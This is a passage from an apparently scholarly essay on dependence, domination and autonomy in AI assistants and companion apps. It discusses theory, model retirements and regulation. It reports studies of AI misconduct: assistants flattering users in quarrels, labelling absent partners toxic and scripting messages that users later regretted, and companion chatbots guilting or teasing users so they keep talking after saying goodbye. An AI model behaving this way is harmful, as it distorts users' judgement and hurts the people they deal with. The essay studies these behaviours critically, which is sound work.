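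Rafeeq Hasan objects that this argument treats a tyrant and a bandit alike, since both have uncontrolled power and differ only in its source. He thinks it leaves out the authority that society gives the tyrant. That is a serious objection in cases like slavery or patriarchy, but it applies less to app companies, because few people think a company has a right to their obedience.

This dispute matters little for the association, because its members have an identifiable operator and the network effect explains that operator's power over them. The structural view is more useful for understanding the mother's situation, because it identifies a loss that remains even if all five companies compete fiercely and behave well. It also suggests a different remedy, since making it easier to switch operators would do little for her, but she could take part without any of them if the school kept a noticeboard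 and a phone list.

### Whether an AI system can dominate

Software sometimes manages warehouse workers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of domination. It assigns their work, cuts their hours if they miss its targets and may dismiss them, usually with no way for them to contest the decision. An assistant that decided by itself whom to admit to the association would have a milder version of the same power.

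Pettit and Lovett hold that only an agent can dominate, and an agent must have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. A company can qualify, since an organised group can have shared aims and act on them. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms don't qualify because they have no will. They think replacing officials with algorithms could even reduce domination, since an algorithm leaves less room for discretion and isn't affected by hunger, pride or bad moods. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have influence over the bank. Otherwise, the algorithm may transmit the will of the people who made it.

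On this view, the association's members have a complaint against the operator but not against the assistant. That seems right for assistants that the operator can correct whenever it likes. Even if such a system counted as an agent, it would be like a foreman, whose power over workers lasts only as long as the owner permits. It also seems right when nobody chose the behaviour. If the model has learned to introduce newcomers to whoever replies fastest, the operator may not have intended this, but it can change the behaviour and the members can't.

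An assistant that pursues goals over long periods and that its operator can't reliably correct is a harder case. If it really had beliefs and desires, republicans would have to accept that the assistant itself dominates people. Otherwise, they would have to treat it as a danger like a storm or a flood, which can harm people but can't dominate them. That would be misleading, since someone built the system and put it in charge. The sensible complaint would then be against whoever gave it power that nobody could take back.

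### Care and the normality of dependence

Critics who start from the ethics of care think republicans have taken the wrong relationship as their model. Babies, the sick and the very old depend completely on people who could easily hurt them. Pettit accepts that, without laws to protect children, even loving parents dominate them. Eva Kittay and Marilyn Friedman find this unreasonable. They argue that someone dominates another person only when she abuses her power or tries to, so a carer who would never harm her charge doesn't dominate him.

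In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that philosophers had mostly written as if people were healthy adults who could look after themselves, when everyone spends part of life unable to do so. In his view, people learn to reason for themselves only because others raise, teach and correct them, and even as adults they need friends to point out their mistakes. A good community is therefore a network of giving and receiving, in which people help those who may never be able to repay them. On this view, anyone who takes independence as the goal misunderstands what a good life is like.

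This is a strong objection to Rousseau, who wrote in *Emile* that the only person who gets his own way is the one who can get it single-handed. It is a weaker objection to Pettit, who can accept that people need one another and still want limits on what they can do to each other. Laws against beating children make abuse risky for parents while leaving children just as dependent on them, and most loving parents never notice these laws. Republicans can also object to the view that domination requires actual or attempted interference. As Victoria Costa notes, that view implies that a wife who avoids her husband's temper by charming him isn't dominated.

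The care theorists still have a point that safeguards can get in the way of care. A nurse who must document every act of kindness has less time to be kind, and an old man may prefer relying on a nephew he trusts to being protected by inspectors. But this objection applies more to care from people we know than to services from companies. In MacIntyre's network, people who receive care may later give it, whether to the same person or to someone else, and those who give it know whom they are caring for. The widow has no such relationship with the company that operates her companion. Nobody there knows that she exists, and if she stopped paying, the care would presumably stop too. An argument for accepting human dependence therefore does not automatically justify dependence on an operator.

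### A benevolent operator

Suppose the operator has never sold data or raised its price, and its founder has publicly promised never to do either. Lovett's early work denied that self-restraint by the powerful can reduce domination. Pettit makes an exception only for inner obstacles that really disable the powerful person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. By that standard, the founder's promise does not make the members freer, however much it improves their lives.

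That is too strict if she would lose something by breaking the promise. Lovett later wrote that any sort of public constraint might count, and a founder who would lose a third of her customers by going back on her word is under one. But that constraint lasts only while customers are watching and have somewhere else to go. She could give the members firmer protection by writing the promise into their contract and lodging a copy of each group's list with an independent body. They would then depend much less on her kindness, or on that of anyone who bought the company from her.

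### A user-owned co-operative

Now suppose the groups buy the company and run it as a co-operative. With 100,000 groups of 40, it has four million members, each with one vote. The users now control the operator's discretion collectively, but no single member can expect to change anything. Democratic states face the same problem, and Pettit's answer is that citizens need an equal share of control. An equal share can be very small, though, and a member who loses every vote may feel that the majority has replaced the company as her master.

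Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this difficulty can't be solved. The people need the power to resist their government to be free from its domination, but that same power lets them dominate any individual among them. Lovett's point about groups that haven't yet organised is less reassuring here than it was for the professor, because a co-operative's majority can already act together through meetings, ballots and officers, and thirty-nine neighbours who dislike the fortieth could vote her off the list.

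A user-owned co-operative therefore needs rules that a simple majority can't set aside, such as a member's right to hear the case against her and to appeal to somebody outside the group. With such rules, the co-operative does better than the kind founder. Members could also contest decisions instead of hoping for a sympathetic reply. Aytac favours such collective control over individual choice alone, provided that it protects disagreement, and thinks joining should cost almost nothing so that anyone affected could have a say.

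### An open protocol

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and anyone can write software that follows an open one. Email and Mastodon both use open protocols. If the association moved to email, each member could choose a provider and still write to neighbours who had chosen another. No company could cut the whole group off, and a member could change providers without asking anyone else to switch. Members would no longer depend on one operator for their ties to each other.

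Some gatekeepers would remain. A member who leaves her provider would lose her address unless she owns the domain name in it. If thirty of the forty neighbours use the same large provider, its spam filter could hide the chair's notices from most of the group. Whoever can change the protocol would also have some power over everyone who uses it, though less than an operator has, because providers can refuse to adopt a change.

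A protocol also does less than an assistant. It delivers messages, but it doesn't introduce newcomers or record that the treasurer needs large print, so somebody still has to keep the list and choose the introductions. Each user could pick their own software for this. Aytac thinks a similar proposal, a market in algorithms for ranking posts, might take power away from platforms. But he is wary of it because people who see different things may find it harder to act together, including against whoever has power over them.

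Removing the operator also doesn't stop users from dominating each other. If a man keeps sending threatening emails to a former girlfriend from new addresses, no single company can shut him out of email. She can block each address as it appears, or go to the police. On a platform with one operator, she could ask the operator to remove him, but the operator could use the same power to remove her.

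## Autonomy: whether judgements and relationships remain the user's own

A member of the association who has moved to email does not depend on any single operator to maintain her relationships. But she may still paste her sister's messages from a quarrel into an assistant, ask who is right, and believe whatever it answers. The worry is that her opinion of the quarrel is then no longer really her own, even though nobody is threatening to cut her off from her sister.

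### Self-government with other people's help

Autonomy is the ability to form one's own judgements and values and to act on them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) follows Kant in describing it as self-governance, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. People can lose some autonomy when they are misled about the facts, adopt someone else's view of what matters, or act in ways that don't fit their beliefs and values.

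A judgement can be someone's own even if other people influenced it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) starts from the view that people become who they are, and form their preferences, through relationships with parents, friends, partners and colleagues. Relational autonomy is self-government understood this way. As MacIntyre argued, people learn from others how to judge for themselves, and as adults they still need friends to correct them.

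On this view, an influence supports a person's autonomy if it leaves her better able to judge, and undermines it if it replaces her judgement or steers her without her noticing. People can also become less autonomous if they lose the friends who used to argue with them, even if nobody has interfered with their choices.

People can lose autonomy without being dominated. Suppose the user-owned co-operative runs a companion and trains the model on members' ratings. Members can vote, appeal decisions and leave easily. After a row with his brother, one member asks the companion whether he overreacted. It assures him that he didn't, and he doesn't ring his brother for two years. He has lost some control over his own judgement, though no one has unchecked power over him. On Pettit's account there may not even have been interference, since nobody was trying to make his choices worse.

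The association's chair is in the opposite position, because the operator has power over her but her judgements are her own. She forms her own opinions of her neighbours. She has read the operator's terms, knows that it could close the group's account tomorrow, and has decided that the service is worth the risk.

One problem can lead to the other. The chair might start toning down her complaints to avoid annoying the operator, and an operator that can change a companion's manner at will could use that power to manipulate people. But the two problems need different remedies, because a right of appeal would protect the chair but not the man, who has no complaint to make.

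### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of distortion, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to think the forest is scrubland (a distorted belief), pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife (a distorted value judgement), or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect what she thinks (a distorted action).

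Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. If moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

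When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it did so mostly by agreeing with the users and seldom by inventing things. These beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking. When users asked Claude to judge their partners morally, it sometimes called the partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave, having heard only one side.

Some users had Claude write their half of a romance. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it supplied exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three to four hours before answering. The users apparently sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. In about 50 instances, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". (A model wrote these summaries to protect users' privacy, and its quotations are illustrative,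 not verbatim.)

Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message Claude wrote for them a week later rarely go back and tell Claude. On the other hand, people regret texts they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection, so some of the people counted may have been unhappy about the reply they got rather than about who wrote the message.

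The larger percentages measure only the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has similar potential power over a patient's beliefs and choices, which is harmful only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interests. A conversation can therefore count towards the 8% even if the user did exactly what she wanted.

The ratings also came from Claude models, and two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), because a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement and also adds to the 8%. Errors matter even more for rare cases. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, those errors would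 account for nearly 500 of them. The contrast between relationships and software is more trustworthy than either figure, since the same model rated both.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false. It was well below average where users had made judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their values, and these users often showed signs of regret.

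This suggests that training on users' approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores replies during training. They had it score replies to 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, and found that picking the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often distortion occurred. On this evidence, ordinary training neither strongly encourages distortion nor removes it.

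Handing a task to an assistant isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. They count the decline of a skill as a loss only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Noticing that one has hurt a friend is presumably such a skill.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

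These conversations can't show whether Claude's agreement changed anyone's mind, since nobody knows what the users would have thought otherwise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with experiments. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much.

The team first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the forum had voted in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded that the intention to clean up was commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. Reddit voters are not a moral authority,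 but they had read the same one-sided account as the models.

The experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas like these and read a reply that either supported what they had done or agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply felt more in the right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends.

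The third experiment was closer to real life. Its 800 participants each talked to a flattering or unflattering model for eight turns about a past conflict of their own. Those who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75).

People trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much flattery affected their judgement, so labelling advice as AI-written may not protect people from this effect.

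None of the experiments had a group that got no advice. The gap could therefore mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more apologetic, or both. The team also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. And some of the 800 may have been right not to apologise, since nobody had heard the other side of their quarrels.

Both models influenced people, so it isn't obvious why flattery that makes someone less sorry would reduce their autonomy while criticism that makes them more sorry would increase it. A possible answer is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, according to an exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). A friend who says "I'd have been angry too, but she had just lost her job" also influences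 you, but gives you something to weigh up and leaves the conclusion to you. The analysis doesn't show that the missing perspective caused the effect, though it seems a plausible explanation.

### Companions that answer a goodbye

Some companion apps also try to keep users talking after they have decided to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics: saying the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, acting hurt, pressing them for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and refusing to let them go.

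In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently work without them. GPT-4o played the users and said goodbye after only four exchanges, so replies to long-standing users may differ. The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies. Some of the apps offer characters that users created, and a possessive reply may come from the way a character was written.

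To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye from a short list. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The table shows how much people did after the reply. The last column is from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to quit the app.

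| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says no | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people in the conversation less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral one. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back because they were angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes as after 15. It increased people's curiosity but not how much they expected to enjoy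 continuing.

The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. After the chatbot role-played grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

These participants hadn't really decided to leave, because the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Staying a minute to hear what someone wants to say is also ordinary good manners. The tactic is more troubling when a real user has decided to go to bed and the chatbot has nothing particular to tell them, because it then changes what the user does without giving them a reason to do it.

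Users' annoyance may not stop operators from using these replies. People who read the replies that begged or grabbed were much more inclined to quit the app. The promise of one more thing made no significant difference to this, although people considered it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. An operator that dropped only the replies that drove users away would therefore still use the promise of one more thing, which worked best.

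### Messages a friend did not write

Flattery and farewell tactics affect the person using the assistant, but when someone uses an assistant to write to a friend, the friend's judgement is also involved. Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, arguing by text. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it suggests and sends them. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and the couple make up.

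Many people would feel that Jamie did something wrong by using ChatGPT for an apology to Kia, but it is hard to say what. Secrecy may not fully explain the feeling, because Kia might still mind if Jamie had told her. Lack of effort may not either, because nobody blames people who apologise easily because they are good at it. Using ChatGPT could show a lack of commitment to the relationship, but Jamie might be insecure about writing and use it because getting the apology right matters so much. For someone who usually avoids arguments altogether, it could even be a sign of commitment.

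Battisti concludes that some acts in a relationship, such as apologies, have value partly because of who performs them. An apology's authenticity also depends partly on whether the other person recognises it as authentic, which Battisti calls second-person authenticity. Couples can therefore have different standards. If Kia is happy with apologies that ChatGPT helped Jamie write, Jamie has presumably done nothing wrong. But Kia can't decide whether she minds if she doesn't know, so openness still matters, even though a lack of it doesn't fully explain the wrong.

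Jamie's autonomy seems safe, since the messages say what Jamie means and Jamie chose to send them. Kia's seems less safe, because she is deciding whether to forgive Jamie and may take the careful wording as evidence of how well Jamie understands her. If ChatGPT supplied the understanding, she is judging on false evidence. This worry applies much less to a message about what time to meet.

In *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report similar concerns among 24 students on an online graduate course in computer science. They held workshops with 12 of the students, wrote 15 short illustrated stories about AI in social life, and interviewed 18 students about the stories. The students worried that such tools would make contact less authentic and could deepen the isolation they are meant to relieve. They also feared losing some of their agency and identity, which people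 form by dealing with others.

They were particularly concerned about what the team calls non-primary users, people affected by someone else's AI who have little control over it and may not know about it. The user's consent does not protect these people. One example is someone who answers an email without knowing that an assistant wrote it. The plumber in the association would be another if a neighbour's assistant recorded that he was tired of newcomers. So would the partner whom Claude called a narcissist, who never had a chance to reply.

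The students were discussing invented products, and they knew more about computers than most people, so the study can't show how common such harms are. It is useful because it identifies people whom studies of users leave out.

An assistant can also affect autonomy by predicting a user's preferences correctly. Schiller and colleagues describe systems that predict what people want and act first as intercepting people's initiatives. They note that a human secretary has her own point of view, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's. An assistant that always declined invitations from a man's old colleagues, because he usually declined them, would be following his preferences accurately. But he might have accepted one in a lonely week and enjoyed it. If preferences develop through contact with other people, the assistant has removed a chance for his preferences to change.

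### When help adds to autonomy

One objection is that people have always asked for advice and for help with difficult letters, and that this often makes them more independent. An anxious person who can't begin a message to her landlord may be able to edit a draft. A teenager who practises a hard conversation with a chatbot may then have it with her father. Knox and colleagues mention that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with mobility problems or multiple sclerosis.

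These cases show that help can support a user's autonomy even if the user will always need it. A man whose illness has left him unable to type may dictate to an assistant for the rest of his life. He depends on it, but it lets him choose whom to write to and what to say. It also doesn't matter much whether the words are his own, as long as he is content to stand by them.

A better test is whether the user would stand by the judgement or action after learning how the help worked and what it left out. The user must also have been able to refuse the help or go against it. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit, which satisfies his immediate desire but works against his wish to be rid of it. A companion that keeps someone up past midnight when she has been trying to get more sleep fails the test in the same way.

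The anxious tenant passes the test if she reads the draft, changes what is wrong and would be happy to explain how she wrote it. The romantic scripts are harder to judge, because some users may have been content with them. Those who said "it wasn't me" seem to fail, unless they were only unhappy with the reply they got. To test the man who stopped ringing his brother, someone would tell him that the companion sides with nearly everyone and ask how his brother might describe the row. If he still thinks he was right, the judgement is his own, even if it is mistaken.

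Researchers could run the same test as an experiment. One group would discuss a quarrel with a flattering model and rate themselves, then read the unflattering model's reply and rate themselves again. The other group would start with the unflattering model and then read the flattering model's reply. If the first group changed their minds much more than the second, their first judgement had probably depended on what the flattering model left out. Reading a second reply would be more informative than seeing the advice labelled as AI-written, since a label doesn't include the other person's side of the quarrel.

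People may judge an AI assistant's help by standards that the help itself has shaped. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of these users might say on reflection that they want to live this way. The team doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. But a user who has asked only Claude whether deferring to it is a good idea hasn't had much chance to reflect. Her approval would count for more if she had also talked it over with someone who disagreed.

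The test is also harder to apply to people who find it difficult to reflect at all. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems, interviewing 31 of them and relying on doctors or relatives for the other 14. Some features kept people involved in understanding and reasoning, while others protected them by limiting what the system would do or handing decisions to someone else. The protective features helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment.

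*The Code That Binds Us* (2024) includes care and autonomy among the values that make a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate, but the two can conflict. Meng and colleagues refer to the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should still be able to make choices and take reasonable risks. For example, a woman with early dementia might want help writing to an old friend whom her daughter distrusts. An assistant would support her autonomy by helping her think through what to say, but would override it by quietly referring the matter to her daughter.

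Meng and colleagues also found that the conflict became less visible as impairment worsened, because people were less able to notice or object to a restriction. Their silence is therefore not evidence of consent. Someone who knew what the woman used to care about would have to ask on her behalf whether she would have accepted the restriction, and that person may be the daughter who requested it.

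## What happened when channels were changed or closed

A relative who restricts an assistant affects one person, but an operator can change a companion for all its users at once, and a government can do the same to a whole country's messaging. Both have happened since 2023, with very different amounts of warning and chances of reversal.

### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from its companion app, Replika. The Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some of them took it as a romantic rejection.

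Users kept their accounts and their companions' names, but a companion that had been affectionate for a year now turned them down, and some users decided it was no longer the same companion. According to research that Lai (2026) summarises in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users compared the change to their companion's death and felt that the company had betrayed them.

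Users could complain or cancel. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February, although nothing obliged it to. Users outside Italy had no say in the regulator's decision or in Luka's choice to apply the change everywhere. Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025.

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Scientific American describes a user called Mike, who told the researcher Jaime Banks that he hoped Anne, the companion he had created, could come back. Banks found that people's options depended partly on what they thought they had lost. Some saw their companion as a character they could describe to another service and tried to recreate it there, while others thought it belonged to the app and so couldn't be moved.

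### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o protest

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicised the launch and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the demonstration. But users complained that they had been given no notice that the old model would disappear. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

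Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work, with 6% doing both. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9% of other posts, and in 16 of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced". Expressions of grief were about equally common whether or not people mentioned choice. Lai suggests that the lack of choice helped turn private losses into a public protest. This is plausible, but people who were already inclined to protest may have used both kinds of language.

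After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it did not always get replies from it. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The switching could therefore affect the conversations that mattered most to people who used GPT-4o as a confidant.

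On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. After the first removal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). Business customers could keep the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Later that year, the company allowed longer transitions for two other old models, giving users of GPT-4.5 30 days and users of o3 90 days (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

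OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the protest, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The percentage understates the loss, since most users didn't pay and so could no longer choose the model, and 0.1% of a service with 500 million daily users would still be 500,000 people. The first reason soon weakened too, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, and anyone who had settled on it as a replacement had to move again within four weeks.

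Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked the company to explain itself and answer for its decisions, 42% asked for access to the model, and about 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. These shares are provisional because GPT-4o mini coded the posts and the reliability checks are unfinished.

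The protest succeeded in August but failed in February, even though it was louder then. The hashtag doesn't explain why, but OpenAI may have had less to lose the second time, since most of its customers had moved on. In Hirschman's terms, the remaining users could still complain, but few others would leave if OpenAI ignored them. Developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, which was some help to people who could build their own chat program. OpenAI withdrew the most recent version from that interface on 17 February and has not released a fixed copy of it.

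### Grief after an update

Boles reports that a team led by Julian De Freitas classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's 2023 update and the launch of GPT-5. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Expressions of sadness and anger about a loss also increased. Among posts that described losing an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

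Given the timing, the updates probably caused the increase, but it's harder to say how many people were upset. If a forum normally has 100 posts, 13 of them negative, then 40 additional negative posts would raise the negative share to 38%, and a dozen determined people could write that many. The team also analyzed what people wrote and didn't diagnose them, and Reddit attracts heavier users. De Freitas expects typical users to react less strongly, and says it isn't clear how much of the reaction comes from the apps' design and how much from users' circumstances.

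The larger increase for Replika is consistent with people having come to it for intimacy. But the updates also differed in other ways. Luka removed something users did with their companions, while OpenAI replaced the whole model and brought the old one back for some users within days.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In 2026, several Chinese operators withdrew AI companions at about the same time. New national rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, applied from 15 July. Five government agencies had issued them on 10 April, after publishing a draft for comment in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) identifies emotional dependence as one of the risks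 that prompted the rules.

The Measures cover services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, summarise the main duties:

- Operators may not pander to users excessively, or induce emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships.
- They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
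- They must remind users that they are talking to an AI system, prompt them again after every two hours of continuous use, and warn those who seem to rely on it too much.
- They must let users copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories.
- They must announce in advance that a service will end, or promptly if advance notice is impossible.
- They must provide working channels for complaints and appeals.

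The rules do not forbid adults from having an AI partner. They require operators to give notice but set no minimum period, and they require operators to allow copying but not in a format that another service can read. An operator could apparently comply by giving users a few days' warning and a text file.

Three large general-purpose assistants withdrew their user-created characters around the deadline. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June and advised users to take screenshots beforehand. ByteDance's Doubao ended the feature on 15 July. News outlets had reported the planned closure by 4 July, and Doubao told users they could view and save their histories until 15 October. Alibaba's Qianwen stopped at about the same time but announced no such period. Doubao's users had less than a fortnight's notice, although the companies had had the final text of the rules for 96 days.

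Other companion apps stayed open with new restrictions. Xingye, for example, blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. ByteDance also kept its companion app Maoxiang open and, in Doubao's notice, suggested it to people who wanted to create new characters. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the Measures forced any particular closure. Users disagreed about whether the law had required Doubao to stop. One argued that if it had, Maoxiang should have stopped as well, so ByteDance must be steering people towards a product that earned more. Others answered that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play.

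### Why saved records did not restore a companion

Yuan and colleagues followed these discussions on RedNote, a Chinese social network popular with young city dwellers, from April to August 2026. They closely read 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and paraphrased quotations to protect users' privacy.

Many users exported their conversations, character descriptions, images and voice recordings, and loaded them into another service. The results often disappointed them, and one person said the move felt like losing a lover for a second time. Some new systems stored the old conversations but didn't bring them up at the right moment, and one companion referred to events that had never happened. Others reproduced the facts but not the companion's manner. The same description may produce a teasing character with one model and a formal one with another. Some services also couldn't send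 messages unprompted, so a companion that used to say good morning now only replied when the user wrote first.

Some users did move their companions successfully. One found that conversation still came naturally and that the new system remembered details from the old one. Another rebuilt the character, model and memories elsewhere and felt that the companion had returned. Earlier research left open whether people can transfer an attachment, and these accounts suggest that some can. Users who moved successfully may also have been less likely to keep posting about the closures, so the discussions may make moving look harder than it is.

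This difficulty also limits how much portability can help. If the association's assistant closed, a complete copy of the member list would solve most of the association's problem, because any program can read names and numbers. But a companion's records don't contain the model that made it seem familiar. To keep that familiarity, a user would need continued access to the model, and few people could run a large one at home even if the operator published it.

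### A different operator and the same exposure

Anyone who moved a companion from Doubao to Maoxiang still relied on ByteDance, and switching to a rival meant relying on that rival's model, memory system and rules. One user worried that the new service might also withdraw its characters. More technical users built their own chat programs around a model that a company supplied over the internet. They controlled the program and the records, but the company could still cut off access to the model.

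Running a model on one's own computer gives the most control, but it takes equipment and skill. When someone recommended this on RedNote, another user answered that they didn't have a computer. A third suggested saving the records now and rebuilding later. Some people kept their old accounts open, hoping the original companion would come back, so they still depended on an operator that had already ended the feature.

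Users also helped each other by sharing export tools and tutorials, setting up support groups and sorting strangers' chat histories. Some complained to the companies, posted bad reviews, organised boycotts or appealed to consumer agencies, regulators and courts. One user who tried to get a refund found that the contact channel no longer existed.

Users disagreed about tactics. Some called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors to their original companions. Others wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, but Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger relationships unrelated to Doubao's decision. Many would have accepted age checks, fees or reminders if they could have kept their companions. They also asked for longer notice, full exports and read-only access, which would have cost the companies far less than running the service indefinitely.

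*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending, even though millions of people form attachments to these systems. Doubao took a small step toward designing one by giving users three months of access to old conversations.

### When the channel connects people to each other

In Nepal, Russia and on WhatsApp, the changes affected services that connect people with one another, or tools inside those services.

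On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and Discord, because they had missed a deadline to register with the authorities. TikTok had registered and stayed available. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested in Kathmandu and other cities on 8 September, and security forces killed at least 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

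Tens of thousands of people then gathered on Discord, a chat service, to discuss who should lead an interim government. Participants in one large group voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office on 12 September after talks that also involved the president and the army. The ban had not stopped people from organising, partly because they could still use TikTok, get around the block and gather in the streets. But the discussion that followed depended on another foreign company, which could have closed the group at any time.

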